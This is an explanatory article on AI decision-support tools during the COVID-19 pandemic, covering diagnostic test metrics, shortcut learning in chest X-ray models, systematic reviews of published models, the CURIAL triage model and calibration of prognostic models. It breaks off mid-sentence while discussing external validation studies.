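# AI as decision support during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the limits of relying on it

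## What AI tools were asked to do during the pandemic

Doctors first saw COVID-19, a respiratory disease, in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019, and the World Health Organization declared it an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020. *Data science and AI in the age of COVID-19* (2021), a report from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, described it as the first pandemic of the age of data science and AI. Researchers, companies, hospitals and governments responded with hundreds of AI tools, mostly programs that learn patterns from past examples. Some read chest scans or blood tests for signs of infection. Others estimated which patients would get worse, forecast the number of cases, or helped decide who should get a test or a hospital bed.

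People looking back on that effort often conclude that AI can support human judgement but cannot replace it. That conclusion covers at least three different claims.

### The decisions of early 2020

*Machine learning to assist clinical decision-making during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Debnath, Barnaby and colleagues, 2020) traces the decisions that followed when, for example, someone with a fever and a cough called a New York hospital in April 2020. The team worked at Northwell Health, the state's largest health system, while the city's emergency departments and intensive care units were over capacity. Staff first had to tell the caller to stay at home, see a doctor or come in; about 15% of people with symptoms would need intensive use of hospital resources. In the emergency department, a doctor then chose between discharge and admission, and between an ordinary ward and intensive care. On the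 ward, nurses needed to know whom to see first in the next four to eight hours, and doctors needed to know who looked stable enough over the next day to move towards discharge. Administrators had to plan ventilators, beds and staff further ahead. Some families had to talk with doctors about how far treatment should go.

Some questions are factual and their answers eventually become known, such as whether a patient has the virus, whether she will get worse, and how many beds the hospital will need next week. Who should get the last ventilator is an ethical question, although estimates of survival are relevant to it.

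In the last week of March 2020, the inspector general of the US health department surveyed administrators at a random sample of 323 hospitals by telephone for *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2020). According to *HHS Survey Spotlights Hospital COVID-19 Strategies*, a summary by the nurse leaders' association AONL, the administrators said that test supplies and protective equipment were running short across the country and that hospitals struggled to keep enough staff. Some hospitals were training anaesthetists and general ward doctors to look after patients on ventilators.

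The standard laboratory test, PCR, could take several days including shipping, and hospitals had to decide whom to isolate in the meantime. Unberath, Ghobadi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support for COVID-19* that missing an infected patient exposed other patients and staff, while isolating too many people used up scarce protective equipment and delayed care for everyone else. The epidemiologist Laure Wynants later recalled that doctors also "really didn't have a clue how to manage these patients." A program that could help with both problems, using the blood tests, vital signs and scans that hospitals already collected, was therefore appealing.

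### Decision support and its degrees

A decision support tool gives a person information, a score or a recommendation, and the person makes the decision. These tools vary greatly in how much of the work they do.

A dashboard of case counts, such as the one Johns Hopkins University ran, supplies information and leaves the reader to work out what follows from it. A score goes further and condenses a patient into a number. Northwell's survival calculator, NOCOS, was built from the records of more than 5,200 inpatients and used seven facts about a patient to estimate the probability of survival. Debnath and colleagues reported in July 2020 that clinicians were already using it. A recommendation names something to do. The same researchers imagined a telephone screening model that would point each caller towards self-monitoring, a doctor's visit or the emergency department. Automatic action, in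 which software acts and nobody decides the individual case, goes beyond recommendation and falls outside decision support.

One organisation could work at two points on this scale at once. Facebook and other online platforms, according to CDEI's *COVID-19 Repository & Public Attitudes* (2021), used software to label posts that contained the word COVID and send readers to factual information, with no person in between. When their software detected possible terrorist or suicidal content, it put the post in a queue for human review. (CDEI is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an expert committee that the UK government set up to advise it on data and AI.)

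The label on the software therefore does not fully determine how staff use it. If a hospital rules that everyone with a score above 60% goes to the isolation ward, and staff apply the rule without exception, the score leads almost automatically to action, even though the code has not changed. Staff can also ignore a recommendation until it becomes little more than background information.

According to Unberath and colleagues, a useful tool of this kind has to address a decision on which clinicians are uncertain or disagree, and its prediction has to lead to a clear action that fits how the ward already works. A correct warning has little value if it arrives when nobody can act on it.

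### How to measure a tool

Most of these tools are prediction models, formulas or trained programs that turn facts about a case into an estimated probability of an outcome, such as infection or death. Software that reads scans can produce false positives and false negatives, just as a chemical test on a swab can, so the same arithmetic applies to both. The figures below follow an example in Science in School's *How to understand a COVID-19 test result*, in which 80 of 100 people have the virus and the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. That infection rate is realistic for people with symptoms who may also have been exposed.

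| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 56 | 1 | 57 |
| Test negative | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 56 of 80, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 19 of 20, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 56 of 57, or 98%. A positive result in this group is almost certainly correct, but a negative result is nearly useless because 24 of the 43 people who tested negative have the virus.

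If 1,000 people take the same test and only 20 are infected, it catches 14 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. Only 14 of the 63 people with a positive result have the virus, so the positive predictive value has dropped from 98% to 22% with no change in the test. Travellers or shoppers being screened are like this second group, while patients in an emergency department in a bad week are more like the first.

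Textbooks treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* does, and predictive value as dependent on the prevalence of the disease. For AI tools, even the stability of sensitivity and specificity is doubtful. *A guide to healthy skepticism of artificial intelligence and coronavirus*, published by the think tank Brookings in spring 2020, gave the example of a model that learns to distinguish the scans of COVID-19 patients from those of healthy people, then starts to fail when patients with ordinary flu arrive. The guide also criticized the common practice of reporting a single percentage for accuracy, at a time when Alibaba was claiming 96% for its scan-reading software. If 90 of 100 people are healthy and 10 are infected, a model that correctly identifies all 90 healthy people but only 6 of the infected is 96%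 accurate, even though it misses 40% of the infected people.

Many tools give a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more infected people but also flags more healthy ones, so sensitivity rises while specificity falls. AUROC, which papers on survival often report as the C index, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 80 infected and 20 uninfected people in the table form 1,600 possible pairs. In 1,064 of those pairs (56 × 19), the infected person tests positive and the uninfected person negative. In another 512, both have the same result, and each tie counts as half. The total is 1,320 out of 1,600, an AUROC of 0.825.

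AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that reported half the true risk for every patient would have the same AUROC as one that reported the true risk. But it would badly mislead a doctor who used its numbers to decide whom to send home. Calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates, therefore needs a separate check.

### How much AI hospitals and governments used

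Naudé (2020), in *Artificial intelligence vs COVID-19*, concluded in April that AI had not yet made an impact, apart from some early outbreak alerts and reports that a number of Chinese hospitals had installed AI-assisted radiology. The models he listed reflected a shortage of data. One team built a model to predict death using data from 29 patients at a single hospital in Wuhan. Another used data from 53 patients at two Chinese hospitals to predict who would develop acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

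Two months later, Unberath and colleagues added another cause, ethics review. Researchers need approval from an ethics board to use patient records, and getting it can take weeks. During the emergency, the boards gave priority to studies that promised patients a direct benefit, such as drug trials. Papers on software for reading scans surged only in late April, well after the first wave had hit Europe and New York.

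The widest survey of actual use comes from the UK, where CDEI began keeping a repository of new uses of data and AI against the pandemic in April 2020. It had logged 118 by the time it reported in March 2021. CDEI called the take-up of AI and machine learning "minimal", with lack of training data a likely reason. It found that conventional data analysis, supported by new data-sharing agreements, had made the biggest difference to health services and public authorities. The exception was vaccine research, where CDEI judged AI central. Its blog post three days later, *Reflecting on the use of AI and data-driven technology in the pandemic* (2021), extended the exception to the whole of healthcare, which accounted for most of the AI in the repository. One entry was a model at Oxford University Hospitals that used routine blood tests and observations to screen patients within an hour of their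 arrival. Its developers had built a web page, which CDEI described as a decision-support tool, to show clinicians and bed managers which patients were at very low risk.

A repository like this is not a complete count. But its compilers were looking for novel uses of data and AI, so if anything they should have overcounted AI, and they still found little of it. They also declined to say which projects had succeeded.

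The same publication carried a survey of the British public, with 12,113 respondents across six online waves between June and December 2020. It asked about digital technology in general, so it doesn't show how much people used AI. Of those who answered, 72% thought digital technology could help in the pandemic response, but only 42% thought it was helping. When asked for the main reason it might fail, 39% doubted that people and organisations would use it properly, while 17% blamed the technology itself. The strongest predictor of confidence in the technology was trust that the right rules were in place to govern it, ahead of age, education or worry about the virus.

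The Turing Institute's report, which drew on workshops with 96 participants in late 2020, was more positive. Its editors credited data scientists with many contributions, while participants complained most consistently about data that arrived late, came in incompatible formats or did not exist. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quoted the report's conclusion that getting through the pandemic without this community "would have been markedly more difficult". That praise covers statisticians and database builders as well as AI developers, so it is broadly consistent with CDEI's finding.

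In July 2021, MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* reported that none of the tools had made a real difference and that some were potentially harmful. The article drew on the Turing workshops, where it described a clear consensus that AI tools had had little impact, and on two large reviews of published models, one by Wynants and colleagues and one by Roberts, Driggs and colleagues. Neither review found a tool fit for clinical use, though Wynants and colleagues considered two promising enough for further testing.

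That evidence does not fully support the headline. The reviewers judged from published papers how researchers had chosen their data and tested their models, but they did not compare patients whose doctors had a tool with patients whose doctors had none. They also could not see which tools hospitals were using. Wynants said some doctors told her they were not allowed to name their software because their hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors. Her fear that some tools had harmed patients is reasonable but unproven. The reviews do show that, for nearly all the published tools that diagnosed patients or predicted their course, nobody had good evidence that they would work on a real ward, so hospitals had no sound reason to rely on them. The reviews do not show how the few better-tested tools performed, and they do not cover forecasting or the allocation of tests.

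### Three readings of the claim

On one reading, "support does not replace judgement" means that the tools were too inaccurate for anyone to hand decisions over to them. That claim applies to particular software at a particular time, and better data or methods could overturn it. Wynants and Driggs were critical, but both thought AI still had the potential to help.

Another reading holds that even an accurate prediction does not settle a decision. Even if a model could predict with certainty which patients would die without intensive care, a doctor would still need to know whether intensive care would save each patient, what the patient wanted, and who else was waiting for the bed. Software may eventually make such decisions, though, because a hospital can write its answers to these questions into a rule for software to apply. The test is then whether such rules do better or worse than doctors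 who weigh each case.

The remaining reading is about accountability, and holds that some choices should stay with a person who can give reasons and take the blame, even if a machine would choose better. Comparing error rates cannot settle whether this is right, but it can show how many more errors result when the person chooses worse than the machine would have. Accountability also justifies keeping a choice with a person only if it exists in practice, and in CDEI's survey 45% of people did not know where to complain if data-driven technology harmed them.

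## Diagnosing COVID-19 from scans and blood tests

Diagnosis is a good place to check whether the tools were accurate enough, because laboratory tests eventually show who had the virus. It also attracted most of the effort. Born, Beymer and colleagues (2021) reviewed 463 papers from 2020 on AI and chest images in *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, and about 72% concerned diagnosis.

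### Why doctors turned to scans

Doctors turned to scans partly because PCR was slow, taking up to 72 hours (Soltan, Kouchaki and colleagues, *Rapid triage for COVID-19 using routine clinical data for patients attending hospital*). PCR also missed infections. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19* (Chen and See, 2020) puts its sensitivity at 71% to 80%, so a negative result did little to rule out COVID-19 in someone with a fever and a cough. A chest scan takes minutes. On an X-ray (a single flat image) or a CT scan (a stack of cross-sections), COVID-19 pneumonia often appears as hazy patches, called ground-glass opacities, in both lungs.

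Other infections also produce hazy patches. *Detection and characterization of COVID-19 findings in chest CT* (Gashi, Kubik-Huch and colleagues, 2021) cites studies that put the specificity of chest CT at only 25% to 33%, mainly because other viral pneumonias look much the same. European radiology societies therefore recommended a narrow use, in which hospitals could scan patients who arrived breathless or short of oxygen to choose between the COVID ward and an ordinary one until the PCR result came back. Chen and See note that Italy's society of medical and interventional radiology did not support CT with AI as a first-line test.

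### How a program learns to read an X-ray

Most of the scan-reading programs were convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters and output a score for each condition of interest. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built their models the same way as several well-known ones, so their methods show how such programs were made.

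The researchers started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it could already detect edges and textures. They replaced its last layer, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with one that had 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other chest findings. They then trained the network on X-rays in batches of 16. After each batch, the training software compared the outputs with the correct labels and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error. The 30 passes through the images took about five hours. Of the 30 resulting versions, they kept the one with the best AUROC on a held-back set of X-rays and measured its performance on another held-back set.

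Training only reduces the model's error on the labels, so the model can use any pattern of pixels that helps, whether or not that pattern is in the lungs.

### Software in real hospitals

Some of these programs reached hospitals. A Chinese team installed its CT system in 16 hospitals in four weeks, and Born and colleagues list it among the 12 most mature projects they found. The system used data from 1,136 patients at five sites. Its developers reported a sensitivity of 97.4%, well above that of radiologists, and a specificity of 92.2%. It failed on scans with several lesions, which is a problem because COVID-19 usually affects both lungs, and on scans degraded by metal or movement. The developers released neither the code nor the data, so outsiders could not check the figures.

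Another CT program, COVNet, took under five seconds per scan and separated COVID-19 from other pneumonias with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Chen and See report these figures and note that its developers never compared it with radiologists reading the same scans.

During the peak in spring 2020, the Kantonsspital Baden, a large Swiss hospital, tried a Siemens prototype that used a neural network to outline hazy areas in CT scans. The software reported three numbers: a score from 0 to 20 for the extent of the opacities, the percentage of the lung they covered, and the percentage that was especially dense. Gashi and colleagues, one of whom worked for Siemens, ran it on 108 scans from 84 patients with positive PCR tests, and on scans of 88 people without COVID-19 symptoms who were about to have emergency surgery. A simpler program that used only the three numbers to classify people as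 infected or uninfected had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 90%.

Those figures come from the easy cases. The team did not fully trust PCR, so they had radiologists grade every scan for suspicion of COVID-19 from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). For the accuracy test they kept only infected patients with a 5 and surgical patients with a 1, which left 126 of the 196 scans. The discarded scans included 45 from people with confirmed infection whose lungs looked less typical, the people for whom a doctor would most want help. In an earlier test by its developers, on a group that included people with other lung diseases, the same algorithm scored 86% and 81%.

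The study also did not test the software as a hospital would use it, since every patient in the infected group already had a positive PCR test before the scan. Gashi and colleagues acknowledged that it was poor at distinguishing COVID-19 from other causes of opacities, and advised caution in using it outside epidemic peaks. It also tended to overdetect disease, giving an opacity score of 1 or more to 74 of the 88 surgical patients. The researchers still concluded that it could be useful for quickly ruling out infection without a radiologist's input.

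### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Using a hazy patch in the lung is ordinary learning, because the patch is a sign of the disease. The small letter that radiographers put on each X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side becomes a shortcut only if its style or position differs between the infected and uninfected images.

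Suppose hospital A supplies 500 X-rays of infected patients and hospital B supplies 500 of healthy people. Hospital A's staff put the letter in the top corner, while hospital B's staff put it halfway down the side. A program that checks only the position of the letter will label all 1,000 images correctly. It will also correctly label any images that the researchers held back from the two collections, so they will report a sensitivity and specificity of 100% and an AUROC of 1.

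Now hospital A installs the program in its emergency department, where 40 of the next 200 patients have the virus. Every image has the letter in the top corner, so the program flags all 200. At hospital B, with the same mix of patients, it flags nobody and misses all 40. Within each hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

DeGrave and colleagues call this arrangement, in which all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, worst-case confounding. They found that many published COVID-19 models had come close to it. Joseph Janizek, one of the three researchers, told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science department where they worked, that the standard remedies fail when source and diagnosis are perfectly associated. A popular family of remedies trains a model to ignore where an image came from, which in this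 case means ignoring the diagnosis as well.

Real image collections differ enough for this to matter. Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the X-rays in two popular public collections and trained a program on what remained. It could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and could predict a COVID-19 diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.68.

Some features fall between a shortcut and a sign of disease. Alex DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that detects from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and raises the probability of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. The association is real, but the doctor already knows the patient's age. She would take the program's answer as new evidence from the lungs, and so count age twice.

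### Markers, arrows and shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues built two collections of X-rays to examine the extent of this problem. The first was modelled on the data used for the popular models. It combined 408 positive X-rays of 262 patients, which other researchers had gathered from journal articles and websites, with 112,120 negative X-rays of 30,805 patients at one American hospital, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The second was meant to be fairer, because its positives and negatives both came from the region of Valencia in Spain and from one research team. It had 1,596 positive X-rays of 1,015 patients and 96,270 negative X-rays of 63,939 patients. However, the Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets came from different periods.

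Networks trained on the first collection did very well on held-back images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own collection and badly on the other, which the team had not expected. Drawing patients from one region had not removed the problem.

The team tested several innocent explanations for the drop. One was that a large network might memorise too much, but the performance of two simpler models fell just as far. Another was that the task had changed, since images from journal articles tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish positives included people with a positive test and clear lungs. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

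They then looked for the features the networks were using. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its influence on the output. Their version, called Expected Gradients, works from the formula

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

where x is the X-ray in question, x′ is a COVID-negative X-ray for comparison, and f is the network's output. The number α runs from 0 to 1, so the method slides gradually from the comparison image to the real one and records how strongly the output responds to pixel i along the way. The average runs over many comparison images and many values of α.

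The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that appeared only in the images from journals and websites, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these other features to look for COVID-19.

As a second check, the team trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. It altered the haziness of the lungs, so the X-rays did contain genuine signs of disease that a network could learn. It also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers nearly always assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class.

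The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. The researchers swapped the side markers on one positive and one negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. The network's output for the negative image rose by 13.85 in log odds, which multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million. That is enough to raise a predicted risk from 1 in 10,000 to 99%. The output for the positive image fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top edge of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

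A map of influential pixels can mislead, but the result of the marker swap is hard to explain unless the networks were relying on the markers. The networks were rebuilt versions of the published models. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers tend to publish directions for making a model instead of the trained model itself, and that the same directions can lead to many different networks. The team therefore trained and audited hundreds of variants. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version of the study in 2021.

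DeGrave and colleagues' results also suggest that external validation, which means testing a model on people from a place or time not used to build it, can miss some shortcuts, although most guidance treats it as the cure for them. It would expose the program in the example above, but other shortcuts may also work in the new hospital. For example, staff X-ray patients from back to front if they can stand, and from front to back if they are too ill to stand. A program that detects only the direction of the X-ray will do better than chance wherever COVID-19 patients are sicker than the people they are compared with, which could include the new hospital. They showed that networks could recognise both the direction of the X-ray and the patient's sex in either collection, and that differences in positioning followed the same pattern in both. So some of the performance that remained on the Spanish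 data may also have come from shortcuts, and they concluded that only a minority of it reflected the disease.

It's unclear how many patients these models affected. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals fear liability. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but outsiders could not tell whether the hospitals used it on patients or only for research.

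### Children, duplicates and circular labels

The systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, one of the two reviews behind MIT Technology Review's verdict, found that such faults were common. The reviewers searched for every paper between January and early October 2020 that described a machine learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212, kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts and 320 after screening full texts, and reviewed in detail the 62 that documented their methods well enough. They judged none of the 62 to be of potential clinical use and rated 55 at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

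Sixteen of the 62 papers used the same public collection of pneumonia X-rays as a comparison group, often without mentioning that its patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a program can separate the two groups by ribcage size.

Duplicated images caused another kind of error. Anyone could upload images to the public collections, and people merged these collections and published them under new names. The reviewers called the results "Frankenstein datasets". In one case, the compilers combined several collections without noticing that one already contained another. A model may then be tested on images it was trained on, and it can score well by memorising them. One team reported an external validation on a collection that included the images they had used for training.

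The labels could also be circular. In several papers, the diagnosis used as the correct answer came from a radiologist's opinion of the same scan that the program was reading. This is incorporation bias, in which the information being tested also helps determine the correct answer. It makes a program look better than it is, because the program is scored on agreement with a reading of the image, not on whether the person had the virus. The Swiss test had a mild form of this bias. Gashi and colleagues took their positive cases from patients with positive PCR tests, but they chose which scans to keep using grades that radiologists had based on the haziness the software was measuring.

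PCR labels avoid this circularity, but a study that uses PCR to define who is infected cannot show that a program is more accurate than PCR, because it counts every disagreement as the program's mistake. Many papers still compared the accuracy of programs and PCR this way.

Only 13 of the 62 papers reported an external validation, and one of those reused its training images. In the other 49, a program could have scored highly whether it had learned to recognize the disease or the source of the data.

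The finding of zero usable models partly reflects incomplete reporting. The reviewers excluded papers in leading journals because the descriptions lacked the detail needed to reproduce the work, and said that exclusion was not a judgement on the quality of the algorithm. Born and colleagues set aside review papers and scored the remaining 437 on a more graded scale. They rated almost 70% as low maturity and 12 (2.7%) as high maturity, and presented this as a milder result than zero.

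A program by Bai and colleagues distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonias on CT with 95% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and did better than radiologists. Chen and See singled out the study as the one that answered their doubts about validation. But Born and colleagues list as a limitation that its COVID-19 patients were in China and its other pneumonia patients in the United States. The program could therefore have scored very well by learning to tell Chinese scans from American ones, and the published figures can't rule this out.

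Among the clinical papers on chest imaging of COVID-19 that Born and colleagues counted, 84% concerned CT, while half of the AI papers used X-rays. Much of this difference arose because researchers used the images they could download. Nearly 70% of the AI papers relied on public collections, which typically held a few hundred patients at most and little information about them. In early 2020, the images in these collections came from journal articles and showed the sickest or most interesting patients.

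### Better data, and a test that used no images

DeGrave and Janizek largely attribute these problems to bad data and think better data would help. Janizek told Physics World that new network designs had made little difference, while changing and improving the data had "a very sizable impact". The two researchers recommended that data be collected with the model's purpose in mind, and that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. They said these steps would not be enough by themselves, and their own Spanish collection supports this, since it looked like better data but still produced shortcuts.

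The best evidence that a diagnostic model could work across hospitals comes from CURIAL, which uses no scans. An Oxford team built it from blood tests and vital signs that emergency departments collect within an hour of a patient's arrival, the approach CDEI had logged in its repository. COVID-19 changes the counts of several types of white blood cell and raises C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. None of these changes is distinctive enough alone to identify the disease, but a model can combine them. Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested two simplified versions in *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*. CURIAL-Lab used vital signs and a few common blood tests. CURIAL-Rapide needed only vital signs and a full blood count, which a bedside machine can produce in ten minutes.

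The training data had the same flaw as the X-ray collections. All 114,957 negatives were emergency visits from before the pandemic, and all 701 positives came from the first wave. Using visits from before December 2019 ensured that no negative was a missed case, but it also meant that the diagnosis matched the period of the visit exactly. The model could therefore have learned to recognise the period instead of the disease, using any changes in laboratory equipment, for example, or in who still came in during lockdown.

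Soltan and colleagues tested the CURIAL models on 72,223 patients at four NHS hospital groups during the pandemic, of whom 4,600 had a positive PCR or similar test. Infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months, so a model that recognised only the date would have had an AUROC of about 0.5. At the three groups outside Oxford, CURIAL-Lab had an AUROC between 0.858 and 0.881, and CURIAL-Rapide between 0.836 and 0.854. Error rates showed no consistent pattern by sex or ethnic group, although Portsmouth had no recorded ethnicity for 22% of its patients.

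The models' ranking of patients held up better than their threshold. The team set the threshold during training so that the models would catch 90% of infected patients. CURIAL-Lab caught 84% in Portsmouth, with a specificity of 71%, and 74% in Bedfordshire, with a specificity of 85%. Different confirmatory tests may explain some of the gap. Even so, a hospital that had bought the model for its 90% sensitivity would have got a different sensitivity, and would have had to test the model on its own patients to measure it.

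By the winter of 2020, hospitals without CURIAL-Rapide would have used lateral flow tests, the rapid swabs that show a line on a strip. Among 3,207 patients admitted in Oxford, the swab detected 57% of infections and almost never gave a false positive, while CURIAL-Rapide detected 78%. Treating patients as suspected cases if either test was positive would have detected 88%, but it would also have sent many more uninfected patients to wait for their PCR results in an enhanced-precautions area. At the model's specificity of 80%, about 570 of the 2,852 uninfected patients would have had a positive result.

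Between February and May 2021, the team ran CURIAL-Rapide live in the emergency department of Oxford's John Radcliffe Hospital. The median time from arrival to result was 45 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for the swab and 7 hours 37 minutes for PCR. Infections had become rare by then, and only ten of the 436 patients who had a PCR test were positive. The reported sensitivity of 87.5% therefore has a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 98%, and only 12% of the patients the model flagged had the virus.

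The study also recorded how the first doctor to see each patient had sorted them, which very few evaluations of these tools did. Doctors had suspected COVID-19 in 53 patients who later tested negative, and the model correctly cleared 31 of them. The paper emphasizes this result, but the model and the doctors wrongly flagged uninfected patients at almost the same rate (specificity was 85.4% for the model and 85.1% for the doctors). The model must therefore also have flagged roughly 30 uninfected patients whom the doctors had correctly cleared.

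CURIAL was about as accurate as a doctor assessing patients on arrival, and better than a swab at ruling out infection. This refutes the view that no such tool was accurate enough to use. The trial doesn't show how doctors would have used the predictions, because the team withheld them to avoid influencing their decisions.

### After PCR caught up

Faster testing removed much of the reason for diagnosing COVID-19 from a scan. Laboratories in richer countries cut the typical wait for PCR results from days to between 12 and 24 hours, and rapid swabs partly made up for the remaining delay. A program that reads X-rays could then save only a few hours, for patients whom staff would test anyway. CURIAL suited this smaller need because it was fast and used data the hospital was already collecting.

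Shortcut learning has remained a problem since the emergency ended. In *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) report AUROCs of up to 0.95 for COVID-19 imaging models, but caution that models trained on data from particular hospitals or scanners often do worse elsewhere. They doubt that many are ready for wide use without extensive external validation. Reviewers had reached much the same conclusion in 2020.

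Researchers have shifted from diagnosing COVID-19 on scans toward grading its severity, without fully solving the first problem. In 2020 the United States began to build MIDRC, a large public bank of medical images that curators check before release, and its organisers have since run competitions on it. The first was for programs that could tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient's PCR test was positive. For the next, Armato, Drukker and colleagues (2025), in *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*, chose what they called a more clinically relevant task, grading how badly the lungs were affected in patients already known to have COVID-19. Twenty-two radiologists supplied the grades, on a scale from 0 to 24, with three readings for each of the 814 test images. Teams submitted nine programs and never saw those images. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the best program scored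 0.885 against the radiologists' combined grade. The individual readings agreed with one another at only 0.68 to 0.74, but a combined grade is steadier than any single reading and so easier to match.

The combined grade was zero, meaning no sign of disease in the lungs, in 26% of the test images, although every patient had tested positive within two days of the X-ray. A program that called those images positive would have to be detecting something radiologists had missed or using something other than the lungs. Born and colleagues list a CT system that identified 68% of infected patients whose scans looked normal, but it used clinical information as well as the image. Grading severity avoids this problem, and because every patient has the virus, a program can't score better by learning which hospital sends the COVID-19 cases. It could still learn other shortcuts, such as a link between one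 hospital's equipment and sicker patients, and the organisers set no rules about which hospitals or machines the images came from.

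## Predicting which patients would get worse

Once PCR results came back within a day, hospitals usually knew who had the virus, but not which of those patients would need a ventilator by the end of the week. A prognostic model predicts a future event, such as death within 30 days. Researchers can check its predictions by following patients until they recover or die. Most of the models from 2020 were not properly checked this way, and several did badly when they were.

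### Right order, wrong risk

Many of these models are logistic regressions. The developers take the records of past patients and fit a formula of this form:

log odds of death = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or oxygen level, and each b is the weight given to that fact. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. Raising the intercept, a, raises every patient's predicted risk but doesn't change how the patients rank by risk.

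Suppose a ward admits 100 patients and a model sorts them into three groups by risk. It ranks the groups correctly, but the risks it predicts for them are wrong.

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 5% | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| Middle | 40 | 20% | 8 | 16 | 40% |
| High | 20 | 50% | 10 | 15 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 20% | 20 | 35 | 35% |

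The AUROC is 0.78, the same as it would be with the correct risks. But suppose the hospital's rule is to monitor closely anyone with a risk of death of 30% or more. The ward prepares 20 monitored beds based on the model, when 60 patients should have one based on their actual risks. The 40 patients in the middle group stay on ordinary observation, and 16 of them die. Their doctors will have told their families that the chance of death was one in five, when it was two in five.

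But if the hospital has only 20 monitored beds and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, the error doesn't change who gets one. Calibration matters when staff compare a patient's predicted risk with a fixed threshold, plan how many beds they need, or tell someone what to expect.

Statisticians summarise calibration with two numbers, an intercept and a slope. The calibration intercept is 0 when predictions are right on average, positive when they are too low and negative when they are too high. On this ward it would be about 0.96, so the true odds of death were about 2.6 times the predicted odds. Adding 0.96 to a would turn the three predicted risks into roughly 12%, 39% and 72%, close to what happened. The calibration slope is 1 when the predictions have the right spread. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks predicted too high and low risks too low.

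### Six hundred models, 29 of them sound

In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) tried to check every published model. They kept updating the review, and the final version, completed in July 2022, covers papers up to 17 February 2021. It leaves out diagnostic models because tests had become easy to get. Its 606 entries include 381 new prognostic models and 225 external validations of existing ones.

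The reviewers rated each entry with a standard checklist that covers the choice of patients, the predictors, the outcome and the statistical analysis. They rated 29 at low risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 545 at high risk. A model rated at high risk would probably perform worse in a hospital than its published results suggest, though it may still work. Most of the problems were in the statistical analysis. For 151 entries, it was the only part of the checklist not rated at low risk, and the reviewers thought better statistical work could have avoided the problem.

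Only 152 of the 593 entries for patients already diagnosed with COVID-19 included a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risks. For the rest, a hospital had no such plot to check whether it was in the same position as the ward described above.

Among the sound studies, the AUROC ran from 0.77 to 0.93 when developers reported on their own new models, and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations. The two ranges mostly describe different models, so the gap between them doesn't reliably show how much performance a good model loses when it moves to a new hospital. The first range covers seven models, most of them built on large datasets. The second comes entirely from one study of 411 patients at University College Hospital London, *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020), which tested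 models published by early May 2020 and a few general scores that predated COVID-19.

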